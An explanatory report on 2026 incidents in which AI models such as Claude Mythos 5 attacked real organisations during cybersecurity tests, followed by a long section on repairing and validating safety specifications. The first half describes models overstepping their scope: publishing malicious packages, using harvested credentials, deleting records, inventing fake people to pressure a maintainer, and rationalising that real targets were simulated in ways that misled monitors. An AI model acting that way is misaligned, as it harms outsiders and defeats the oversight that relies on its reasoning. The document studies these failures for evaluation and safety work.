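People most readily accept an innocent explanation for a model's behavior when the test has an obvious fault. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each found that models had attacked real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. Mistakes by the testers had helped make the attacks possible in both cases. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test, but withdrew that conclusion six weeks later.

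The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Testers run them with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off to find out what the model can do.

### Anthropic's first verdict

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached the systems of three real organisations. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), the company traced this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, which had accidentally left internet access on. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The trade press took the same view. In *Anthropic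 AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Simmons (2026) drew lessons about how companies should control access.

The initial verdict rested on the models' written reasoning, which regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew that verdict. The company said that it had been in a hurry to disclose, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It now faulted the models as well, for recklessness and for biased reasoning that favoured whatever justified carrying on. It also reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

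The test's own faults were serious:

- All four prompts said that the model had no internet access, which was false.
- None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.
- One test shut down its own target after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it.
- In another, the model tried eight times to give up an impossible task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

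These faults explain how the models came to be on the real internet with a task they couldn't finish, but they explain less well what the models did next. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. One of the machines that installed the package leaked a password, which the model used to enter a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into a system that happened to be near its target on the network.

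### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic used resampling to work out how much of the fault lay with the test and how much with the models. Investigators cut the record of a run just before an important decision, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another model simulated the network's replies, so nothing reached a real system. If a model attacked because the test had misled it about some fact, giving it the correct information should stop the attack.

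| Model | What the investigators added to the record | How often the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45%, the same as without them |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was a live host on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67%, compared with 69% without it |
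| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note from the user forbidding access | 0% |

For Mythos 5, the question was whether the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs that the internet was real, and in about 88% of replays with them. The model went ahead about as often with the signs as without them, so an honest mistake about its surroundings can't be the whole explanation.

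Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was conclusive, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package. A model indifferent to real victims would have continued, so the replays reveal a narrower fault. Mythos 5 did not treat a serious possibility of harm as a reason to stop.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that the company had agreed to take part. It already recognised that the company was real, so further proof of this made no difference, but signs that it lacked permission sharply reduced its attacks. Most of those that remained under the notice involved reading pages or data. This puts more of the blame on the missing statement of scope, but Opus 4.7 was still partly at fault because it questioned its authority in only 1.5% of replays. When investigators asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked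 who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no such permission.

The research model's case is more mixed. It stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so the stop is weak evidence of good judgement. In another experiment, the investigators gave it a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and resampled from around the time it found its target dead. It gave up within four turns every time, so the lack of an exit had contributed a good deal to what it did next in the original run.

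Another experiment tested how the models interpreted the evidence. Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs that the original had received, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, while the original had treated only 1% that way in its reasoning during the run. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% for fresh copies and 31% during the run. If the outputs themselves had been misleading, they should have misled the fresh copies too.

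The fresh copies had not read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, so some of the gap may be the test's fault. Better evidence that the model was also at fault comes from pausing the Mythos 5 run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model had settled on the PyPI plan and had dropped to about 15% by its 250th action. The false statement was in the prompt throughout, so it can't explain the drop. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's previous steps bias its reading of new evidence.

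The investigators saw a similar effect when they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A sentence about scope in the original prompt would have been hundreds of turns old by the time the package was uploaded. It might have kept the model from starting the plan, but these figures give little reason to rely on it afterwards.

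Tools for reading the model's internal activity hinted that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic treats that result as inconclusive.

### How often models did it in a simulation

A handful of runs can't establish how prone a model is to such behaviour. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

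Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an AI auditor ran the simulation and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. It adds that nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear permissions, and that in every harmful run the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

The comparison with newer models also needs some care, because three models older than Mythos 5 (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) had rates of 21 to 27%, slightly lower than the newer pair. Mythos 5 looks like an exception on this measure. The newer models did improve on the older ones in a separate test of whether models try to break out of their test environment. Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, compared with 48 to 70% for the three older models.

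### The institute's incident

UK AISI's case began differently, because its testers had deliberately turned on internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

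| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

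The institute listed its own mistakes from the start. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because the testers had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need telling. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules, which pushes a model towards forbidden solutions. But the faulty prompt was not necessary for the behaviour, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

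Differences between the models also suggest that the model was partly at fault, though less strongly than the table implies. The nine runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. A weaker model might also have failed to get far enough to attack anyone. In August the institute described its evidence about what the agent had understood as mixed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic's early response to this incident already named both security controls and model behaviour as causes.

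### Acting one way and answering another

The institute's full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 23 October alongside Anthropic's parallel one. When a long run outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The investigators produced such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real.

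Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns on a simulated network, and separately asked it whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as out of scope and harmful more often than not. Yet it continued in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's notes, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Testers would normally put such an order in the prompt, and a model may give less weight to its own notes. The investigators also counted replays in which the model only prepared for an attack as continuing.

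Even so, the experiment settles whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it couldn't tell that the maintainer was real, which the August report had left open. If that were the only reason, the model should have stopped once it could tell. Both halves of the experiment used the same summaries, so the model had the same information each time. It correctly concluded that the maintainer was real when someone asked, but didn't act on this without being asked.

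Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

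### Invalid justifications

When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it gave reasons that an investigator in a hurry might accept. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Mythos 5 cited this as evidence that an AI ran the project, but many human programmers use AI assistants and have this file too.

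Some of the other justifications were circular. One was that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be an outsider. This used the rule that should have stopped the attack as a reason to continue it. It also assumed that the exercise's designers had intended this attack, which was the point in dispute. Another justification was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

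A simple way to test such a reason is to ask how likely the same observation would be if the target were real. If a real maintainer is about as likely to have the file as a staged one, the file is no evidence either way.

Every invalid justification in the catalogue favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning alone should have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task. However, the investigators knew the maintainer was real when they drew up the list, so they could easily have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion.

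Automated monitors fall into the same trap as people. Anthropic ran the record of the PyPI incident through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When investigators removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's verdict of 30 July had gone wrong in much the same way. An investigator can guard against this by judging the actions first and reading the model's reasons only afterwards. The reasoning is still worth reading, since neither investigation could have got far without it. (It was less persuasive in the other two cases, where the monitor would have raised an alarm with the reasoning included.)

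### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a stated target and an outsider whom the model could attack instead. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. These rates are lower than in Anthropic's simulation partly because the researchers counted only attempts to deliver the code, while Anthropic also counted earlier steps such as faking an identity.

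A low rate can have different causes. When GPT-5.5 did not carry out the attack, the reasons in its output were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. For Opus 5.5, the reasons were mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than Opus 5.5's.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations explain the improvement in Anthropic's newer models differently. Anthropic credits better training. In September it reported that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. It released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers omitting the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a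 half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider set of such exercises. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

The institute thinks the newer models may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The institute therefore says it can't confidently credit the newer models' lower rates to better alignment.

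Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, since the two versions it compared started from the same half-trained model. But those scores also came from simulated scenarios, so the extra exercises might have made the model quicker to recognise a test as well. Separating the explanations would require comparing old and new models in runs that neither identifies as a possible test, and the institute says it is still working on making its simulations realistic enough for that.

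### A faulty test does not clear the model

In both cases the model was at fault as well as the specification or the test, which suggests a general rule that proving a fault in either of those does not clear the model. Once investigators have proved that the test's assumption about internet access was false, they can explain the failure without finding another fault. The model may still have done something wrong, so they need to examine its conduct separately.

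Resampling can do this in two ways. Investigators can correct the test's fault in the replay and see whether the behaviour goes away, or leave the fault in place and see how other models behave. Anthropic did both. In replays that started just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back from the next step every time, while Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. All three models had the same history and the same false prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference.

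In the research model's run, by contrast, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 almost always went ahead too when replayed from the point where the research model turned on neighbouring machines. When several good models make the same mistake, the test is more suspect, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back in about 85% of replays, so the mistake was avoidable. These comparisons covered a single turn, and each model had to continue from actions another model had taken.

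Under this rule, a test can still be faulty when the model isn't. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes in the airline's policy once the policy included its purpose, so the wording was mostly to blame. But Mythos 5 continued after corrections that should have been enough to stop it.

When the test and the model are both at fault, both need fixing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and changes to how the institute designs them. Anthropic has expanded its alignment training, and METR is independently reviewing Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic believes these incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably true, but the models would still have had the same tendencies, and nobody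 would have found out.

### What bad behaviour in a simulation proves

Much of the case against the models comes from replays, and a critic could object that these are weak evidence because the people in them don't exist. A model that correctly identifies them as not real and attacks them has harmed nobody, and it might behave quite differently towards a real person.

Mythos 5 output "this is a simulation" during attacks on real systems as well as simulated ones, which weakens the objection. Suppose that a model makes this statement in 90% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones, and that an investigator initially thinks the two equally likely. After reading the statement, the investigator should put the chance of a simulation at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The statement barely helps to distinguish a simulation from a real system, so a model that treats it as permission to attack will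 eventually attack a real target. Such remarks also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation.

The replays are also more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating rates. If a notice forbidding access cuts Opus 4.7's attacks from 69% to 23%, the artificial setting can't easily explain the difference, because it was present in both conditions. The artificial setting is a stronger objection to using a figure such as 60% or 82% as a forecast of real use.

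Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning says that it is in a simulation. But they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of their replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. In 89% of runs across the 100 scenarios, it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. They still reported its attacks, because its instructions had put the targets out of bounds whether or not they were real.

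## Repairing a specification without making it too weak

Suppose the developer of the coding agent finds that only the rule is at fault. In the decisive rerun, the agent noticed the user's file and chose another name for its script. The developer now has to change the rule "never delete a file without the user's confirmation" to allow what the agent did. Almost any change will do this, including removing the rule, so if the agent then passes, that is no evidence that the repair is good.

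### Which behaviours a change lets in

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, treat the meaning of a formal specification S as the set of behaviours it admits, written ⟦S⟧. A new version S′ is a weakening of S if

⟦S⟧ ⊂ ⟦S′⟧,

which means that S′ accepts every behaviour that S accepted and at least one more. The change lets in the behaviours in ⟦S′⟧ \ ⟦S⟧, those that S′ accepts and S rejected. If I is the set of behaviours that people would accept, the weakening does no damage as long as

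⟦S′⟧ \ ⟦S⟧ ⊆ I.

People can judge individual runs even though nobody can list all the runs a specification should allow. If the original and repaired specifications are both formulas, a solver can search for runs that the repaired one allows and the original forbids, and the people responsible can decide whether they want each one. If the rule is in plain English, someone has to think of the examples.

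The smallest weakening would accept the one run that failed and nothing else. The developer could exempt the deletion of "temp_task_solver.py" at 14:32 last Tuesday, but the agent would fail the check again the next time it deleted a similar file. A useful repair has to cover a class of similar runs, which may include runs that nobody would accept.

Some changes let in certain behaviours and shut out others, so they are not weakenings in this sense. They need examples of both kinds.

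### Five kinds of repair

The usual repairs run roughly from narrow to broad:

| Repair | What it lets in | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a definition | Behaviours that the wrong definition caught by mistake | The rule is sound, but one of its terms covers the wrong things |
| Add an environment assumption | Any violation of the rule while the assumption is false | Something in the real surroundings enforces the assumption |
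| Add an exception | Every behaviour that meets the exception's condition | People accept the whole class, and the check can recognise its members |
| Relax a threshold | Everything between the old limit and the new one, in all circumstances | Someone who understands the system has judged the new limit safe |
| Delete the rule | Everything that only this rule prohibited | The rule protects nothing, or another rule gives the same protection |

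The order is only a rough guide, because the form of a repair doesn't determine how much it weakens the specification. In Babikian and colleagues' car engine example, one repair raises the limit, which allows slightly higher engine speeds at any time. The other suspends the limit after a spell of nearly full throttle. This allows any speed during the suspension, even 9,000 rpm, although it looks more cautious. Neither repair allows everything the other does, so they can't be ranked by how much they weaken the specification. An engineer has to decide which extra behaviours the engine can survive.

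Two repairs of different kinds can also be equivalent. For example, defining "a file" as any file the agent did not create has the same effect as adding an exception for files it did create.

### Why an added assumption weakens a rule

An environment assumption looks like a statement about the world rather than a concession to the system. Könighofer and colleagues write specifications in a form that makes the concession visible:

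A → G

The system must provide the guarantees G whenever its environment satisfies the assumptions A. Adding an assumption B gives

(A ∧ B) → G.

The new formula accepts every run that the old one accepted. It also accepts runs in which A is true, B is false and the system violates G.

If the developer adds the assumption that a user is available to confirm deletions, the agent can delete the user's thesis at night, when nobody is available, and still pass the check. If the assumption is never true, adding it has the same effect as removing the rule.

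Adding an assumption to a specification is more dangerous if the system can affect whether the assumption holds. If a rule applies only while the user answers questions promptly, an agent can avoid the rule by asking a question where the user won't see it. The check then stops protecting people, even if the agent didn't intend to avoid the rule.

It is usually better to state what the system must do when the assumption fails. For example, the rule could require an agent with no user available to leave the file alone and mention it in its final report. The check can then still catch a bad deletion at night.

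In Könighofer and colleagues' method, an engineer takes a bad run and changes the outputs to the desired ones, marking values that don't matter as "don't care". As a related precaution, the tool warns the engineer if the inputs in that run violate the assumptions, since the specification then doesn't require the system to provide its guarantees.

### Repairing the deletion rule

The developer considers two exceptions. One is "except temporary files", where a temporary file is any file in a temporary directory or with "temp" in its name. The other is "except files this session created and no one else has changed". In the notation used earlier, where H means "at every step so far" and O means "now or at some earlier step", they are:

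- Temporary files: H (delete(f) ⇒ O confirm(f) ∨ temp(f))
- Own files: H (delete(f) ⇒ O confirm(f) ∨ own(f))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and own(f) is true if the session created f and nobody else has changed it since.

To compare versions of the specification, the developer needs a must-fail set, which is a fixed collection of bad behaviours that every version must reject, and a must-pass set of acceptable behaviours that every version must allow. A case includes no confirmation unless one is stated.

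| Behaviour | Original rule | Except temporary files | Except own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must fail** | | | |
| The agent deletes the user's thesis from the documents folder | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The agent deletes a report that the user keeps in a temporary directory | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The agent renames the user's notes "temp_notes" and deletes them | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
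| The agent overwrites a user's file called "temp_task_solver.py", then deletes it | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The agent creates a temporary file, the user adds notes to it, and the agent deletes it | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The agent deletes all files ending in ".tmp" from a temporary directory, including a colleague's | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Must pass** | | | |
| The agent creates a script in a temporary directory, runs it and deletes it | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
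| The agent does the same in the project folder, with an ordinary file name | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The agent's script writes a second file to a temporary directory, and the agent deletes both | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The user confirms the deletion of an old report, and the agent deletes it | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The exception for temporary files allows five of the six bad behaviours and still rejects an acceptable one. A temporary file's name and location are poor evidence of who owns it, and the agent can change both. The exception for the agent's own files gives the right result in all ten cases.

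That result depends on careful definitions. Renaming or overwriting a file must not count as creating one, or the agent would own the user's notes after renaming or overwriting them. "This session" must include programs that the agent started, or the second file in the must-pass set would have no owner. The check also needs a record of who created and changed each file. If that record is missing, the safe choice is to treat the file as the user's.

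Ten out of ten is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer wrote the exception with these cases in mind. Someone else should add more cases without seeing the new wording. Two possible cases expose gaps in every version of the rule, including the original. An agent could overwrite a user's file without deleting it, which a rule about deletion doesn't forbid. It could also delete a file based on an old confirmation, because confirmations never expire. Closing these gaps requires a stronger specification, even though the original rule was too strict in other respects.

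The sets of examples of right and wrong behaviour should stay fixed during the repair. The pipeline for *AuXSpec*, which has AI models write formal specifications for programming problems, freezes these examples before any model starts writing. When a specification fails, the repair may change only the faulty block, so a model can't fix one part by loosening another that has already passed.

### Searching for the smallest repair

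When requirements conflict, a program can find which ones to consider weakening. Könighofer and colleagues use an algorithm called delta debugging, which splits the requirements into two halves and tests whether either half is impossible to meet on its own. If one is, the algorithm discards the other half and repeats the process. If neither is, the conflict involves requirements from both halves, so the algorithm tests smaller pieces and also tries removing each piece from the whole. It stops when dropping any one of the remaining requirements would remove the conflict among them.

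The developer's conflict between confirmation before every deletion and an empty temporary directory can't be reduced any further, because an agent could meet either requirement on its own. The developer can repair it in three ways:

- Exempt the agent's own files from confirmation, which lets in unconfirmed deletions of those files.
- Allow leftover files when the user hasn't agreed to their deletion, which lets in some clutter.
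- Assume that the user will agree, which lets in any violation when the user doesn't.

As with the bus controller, the choice depends on intent.

An engineer can look for a missing assumption by starting with the inputs that defeat every possible system and asking what condition would exclude them. Here, that input is a user who never answers. Assuming that the user always answers isn't enough, because the answer may be no. The requirements become achievable only under the assumption that the user eventually agrees to every deletion. No real user guarantees that, so the engineer should reject the assumption.

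An assumption that demands less of the environment generally exempts fewer runs from the guarantees. An engineer who needs an assumption should therefore look for the least demanding one that resolves the conflict, then check that it is true.

### Vacuous passes

A repaired rule can pass vacuously, because the situation it governs never arises. If the agent deletes nothing in any test run, every version of the deletion rule passes, however badly it is worded. Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about a fifth of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design.

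Their test replaces part of a formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and repeats the check. If the harder formula also passes, the original part made no difference to the result. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, similarly describe vacuity detection as looking for properties that would still hold if they were stronger.

For the rule with the exception for the agent's own files, the developer can try three replacements:

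| Part replaced with "false" | Resulting formula | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after the arrow | H (delete(f) ⇒ false) | The agent deleted nothing |
| own(f) | H (delete(f) ⇒ O confirm(f)) | No run needed the exception |
| O confirm(f) | H (delete(f) ⇒ own(f)) | The agent deleted only its own files |

If the agent deleted nothing, the developer needs different test tasks. If no run needed the exception, the developer hasn't tested the repair. An agent that deletes only its own files may be careful, and that pass needs no correction, but the developer still has to test what happens when a user confirms or refuses.

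*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites reports that engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem, although Beer and colleagues had earlier said that such passes always point to a real one. The paper adds that some definitions of vacuity take so much computation to check that users may wait a long time for results they don't care about. A developer who has just repaired a rule can save time by first checking the changed part for vacuity.

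### Deliberately broken systems

To find a requirement that nobody wrote, engineers can break a system on purpose and check whether it still satisfies the specification. Replacing parts of a formula can't reveal a missing requirement.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, each of which keeps copies of the same data on several servers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, 3 in the verification tools and 2 in the specifications. In more than eight months of work, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four unverified systems within a year. The proofs were therefore valuable, but only for what the specifications covered.

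One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. A network can deliver the same request twice, and a server that carries out both copies of "add 1 to the counter" adds 2. IronFleet's servers recognised duplicates, but their specification didn't require them to. The researchers switched off this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered system still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but disputed that it was a bug. They said they had known about it and that, as they understood the property they set out to prove, it did not include protection from duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once. Either way, a user who knew only that the system had a proof could have wrongly assumed that the proof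 ruled out duplicates.

The other specification bug was in a small test program for a system called Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second program reads the post and, if it finds that word, should check that the photo is there. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, which could never fail because the program had already found the word in it.

Neither bug caused the servers to misbehave, because the servers' programmers had done more than the specifications required. A weakness in a specification becomes harmful when somebody later makes a mistake that the specification should have caught. Similarly, if a developer loosens a safety rule too far, the current model may behave exactly as before, and the lost protection may matter only when a later model behaves unsafely in a way the original rule prohibited.

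Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to find such gaps. It randomly disables conditions, updates and statements in a program and looks for altered versions that still pass. On three relevant functions in IronFleet, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that disabled the protection against duplicates.

Developers can also use broken systems to test the checking tool. Because of a fault in IronFleet's build tool, a crash in the prover could make any program appear verified, even one that asserted "false". A single obviously wrong program in the must-fail set would have exposed this if the developers had run it under the same conditions.

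In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) apply the idea to properties that a language model writes for hardware designs. They make 20 faulty copies of a design, called mutants, and count how many the properties reject. If the properties reject less than 85% of the mutants, not counting those that are no longer meaningful hardware, the language model receives the mutants that were not rejected and tries to strengthen the properties.

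Six of the seven designs reached between 90 and 100%. The other, a memory controller, stopped at 36.8% after four rounds. Many of its mutants changed only internal timing, which had no visible effect within the number of steps the checker explored, so no property could have caught them. A surviving mutant therefore needs the same judgement as a failed check, because the specification may be too weak or the change may not matter.

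This method assumes that the original design is right. If a language model keeps strengthening properties until they reject every variation, they may also prohibit acceptable alternatives, so the developer needs a set of acceptable designs that must pass alongside the mutants that must fail. For the deletion rule, the developer could build one agent that never checks who owns a file and another that deletes by pattern. The repaired rule should reject both but accept a careful agent that works differently from the current one.

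### Rerunning earlier models

Scores under a repaired specification are not comparable with scores under the original. Suppose an older agent failed 40 of 500 tasks (8%) under the original deletion rule, and a new agent fails 12 (2.4%) under the repaired one. If 30 of the older agent's failures were harmless deletions of its own scripts, it would have failed only 10 tasks under the repaired rule, so the new agent is no better despite its lower reported failure rate.

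The developer can regrade the older agent's saved runs under the revised rule if the records include who created and changed each file and the agents never saw the rule. If the rule was part of their instructions, new wording may change what they do, so the older agent has to repeat the tasks. If that agent is no longer available, the developer can grade the new agent under both versions of the rule and compare the two agents only under the original.

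Adjusting the old scores by a fixed amount is not enough, because a repair can change some models' scores much more than others', as Anthropic's corrections to the airline tasks did.

### Measuring specifications that AI models write

AI models increasingly write specifications, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to tell whether a specification is strong enough. Many of these methods measure postconditions, which are statements that must be true when a program finishes. Counting false alarms isn't enough, because the postcondition "true" never raises one and so gets a perfect score, as *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one, and measures the share that a specification rejects.

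In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) measured both qualities on 420 tasks from 121 real software projects. They ran each postcondition on the correct program and on an average of more than 20 faulty versions.

| Model | Accepted the correct program | Also rejected every faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |

Claude did better on false alarms alone, but GPT-5 did better when strength was also counted. Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 faults that these models' postconditions had missed. In 78% of them, the postcondition constrained the program's result too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range.

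Weak specifications were less of a problem in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). Only 28% of the specifications by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model evaluated, passed all their tests, but those that did were usually precise enough to reject wrong programs too. The most common problem was invalid syntax in Rocq, a language for formal proofs. How often weakness is the main problem therefore seems to depend on the language and the tasks.

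Newer models do much better. *AuXSpec* reports results on Verina, a set of 189 programming problems, where a generated specification has to agree with a human-written one on test cases:

| Model, one attempt | Without examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| AuXSpec-27B, trained for this task | 84.5% | 91.9% |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol examples of the desired behaviour doubled its score. People who ask a model to repair a rule could probably also benefit from giving it examples as well as a description, as long as they keep other examples back for testing.

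Repair is harder when the model can also see a faulty program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a description of a task and a program that did it wrongly, without mentioning the error. A good specification should have made the program fail. Across 903 wrong programs, each model produced a specification that the researchers' automatic test judged faithful in only about a quarter of cases. (They had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the test left many complex specifications unclassified, so the true share may be higher.)

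Some wrong programs passed verification, including 33 from GPT-5.5. Of those 33, 6 had specifications that were too weak and 27 had specifications that matched the faulty code. Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications up to three times, using the verifier's messages. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications was highest after one revision and then fell. Failed proofs had encouraged the model to change the specification when the program needed changing. A developer who asks a model to repair a rule after a failed safety check should expect the same risk.

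Dai and colleagues try to catch errors by having a model formalise the same task twice, in two specially built languages that force it to structure the statement differently. They accept the result only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. Choosing the model's most common specification instead can fail. One of their tasks is to find the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. The most common specification, which appeared in 8 of 30 attempts, accepted every right answer but also accepted −1 for every list. Only 5 attempts produced a correct specification.

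The specifications that the method accepted, counting only those that allowed the right answers, rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on one benchmark and 96.2% on a harder one. The figures for the strongest competing method were 92.8% and 78.3%.

Expert review is still necessary, but it misses errors too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification that experts had labelled "strong" until an automatic measure showed that it allowed wrong results. When experts reviewed 100 specifications from the AuXSpec models, all of which had passed every automatic check, they found errors in 10. All ten errors were in the part that defines which inputs are valid. That part works as an assumption, so if it excludes an input by mistake, the specification requires nothing of the program for that input.

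## How specifications are weakened until models pass

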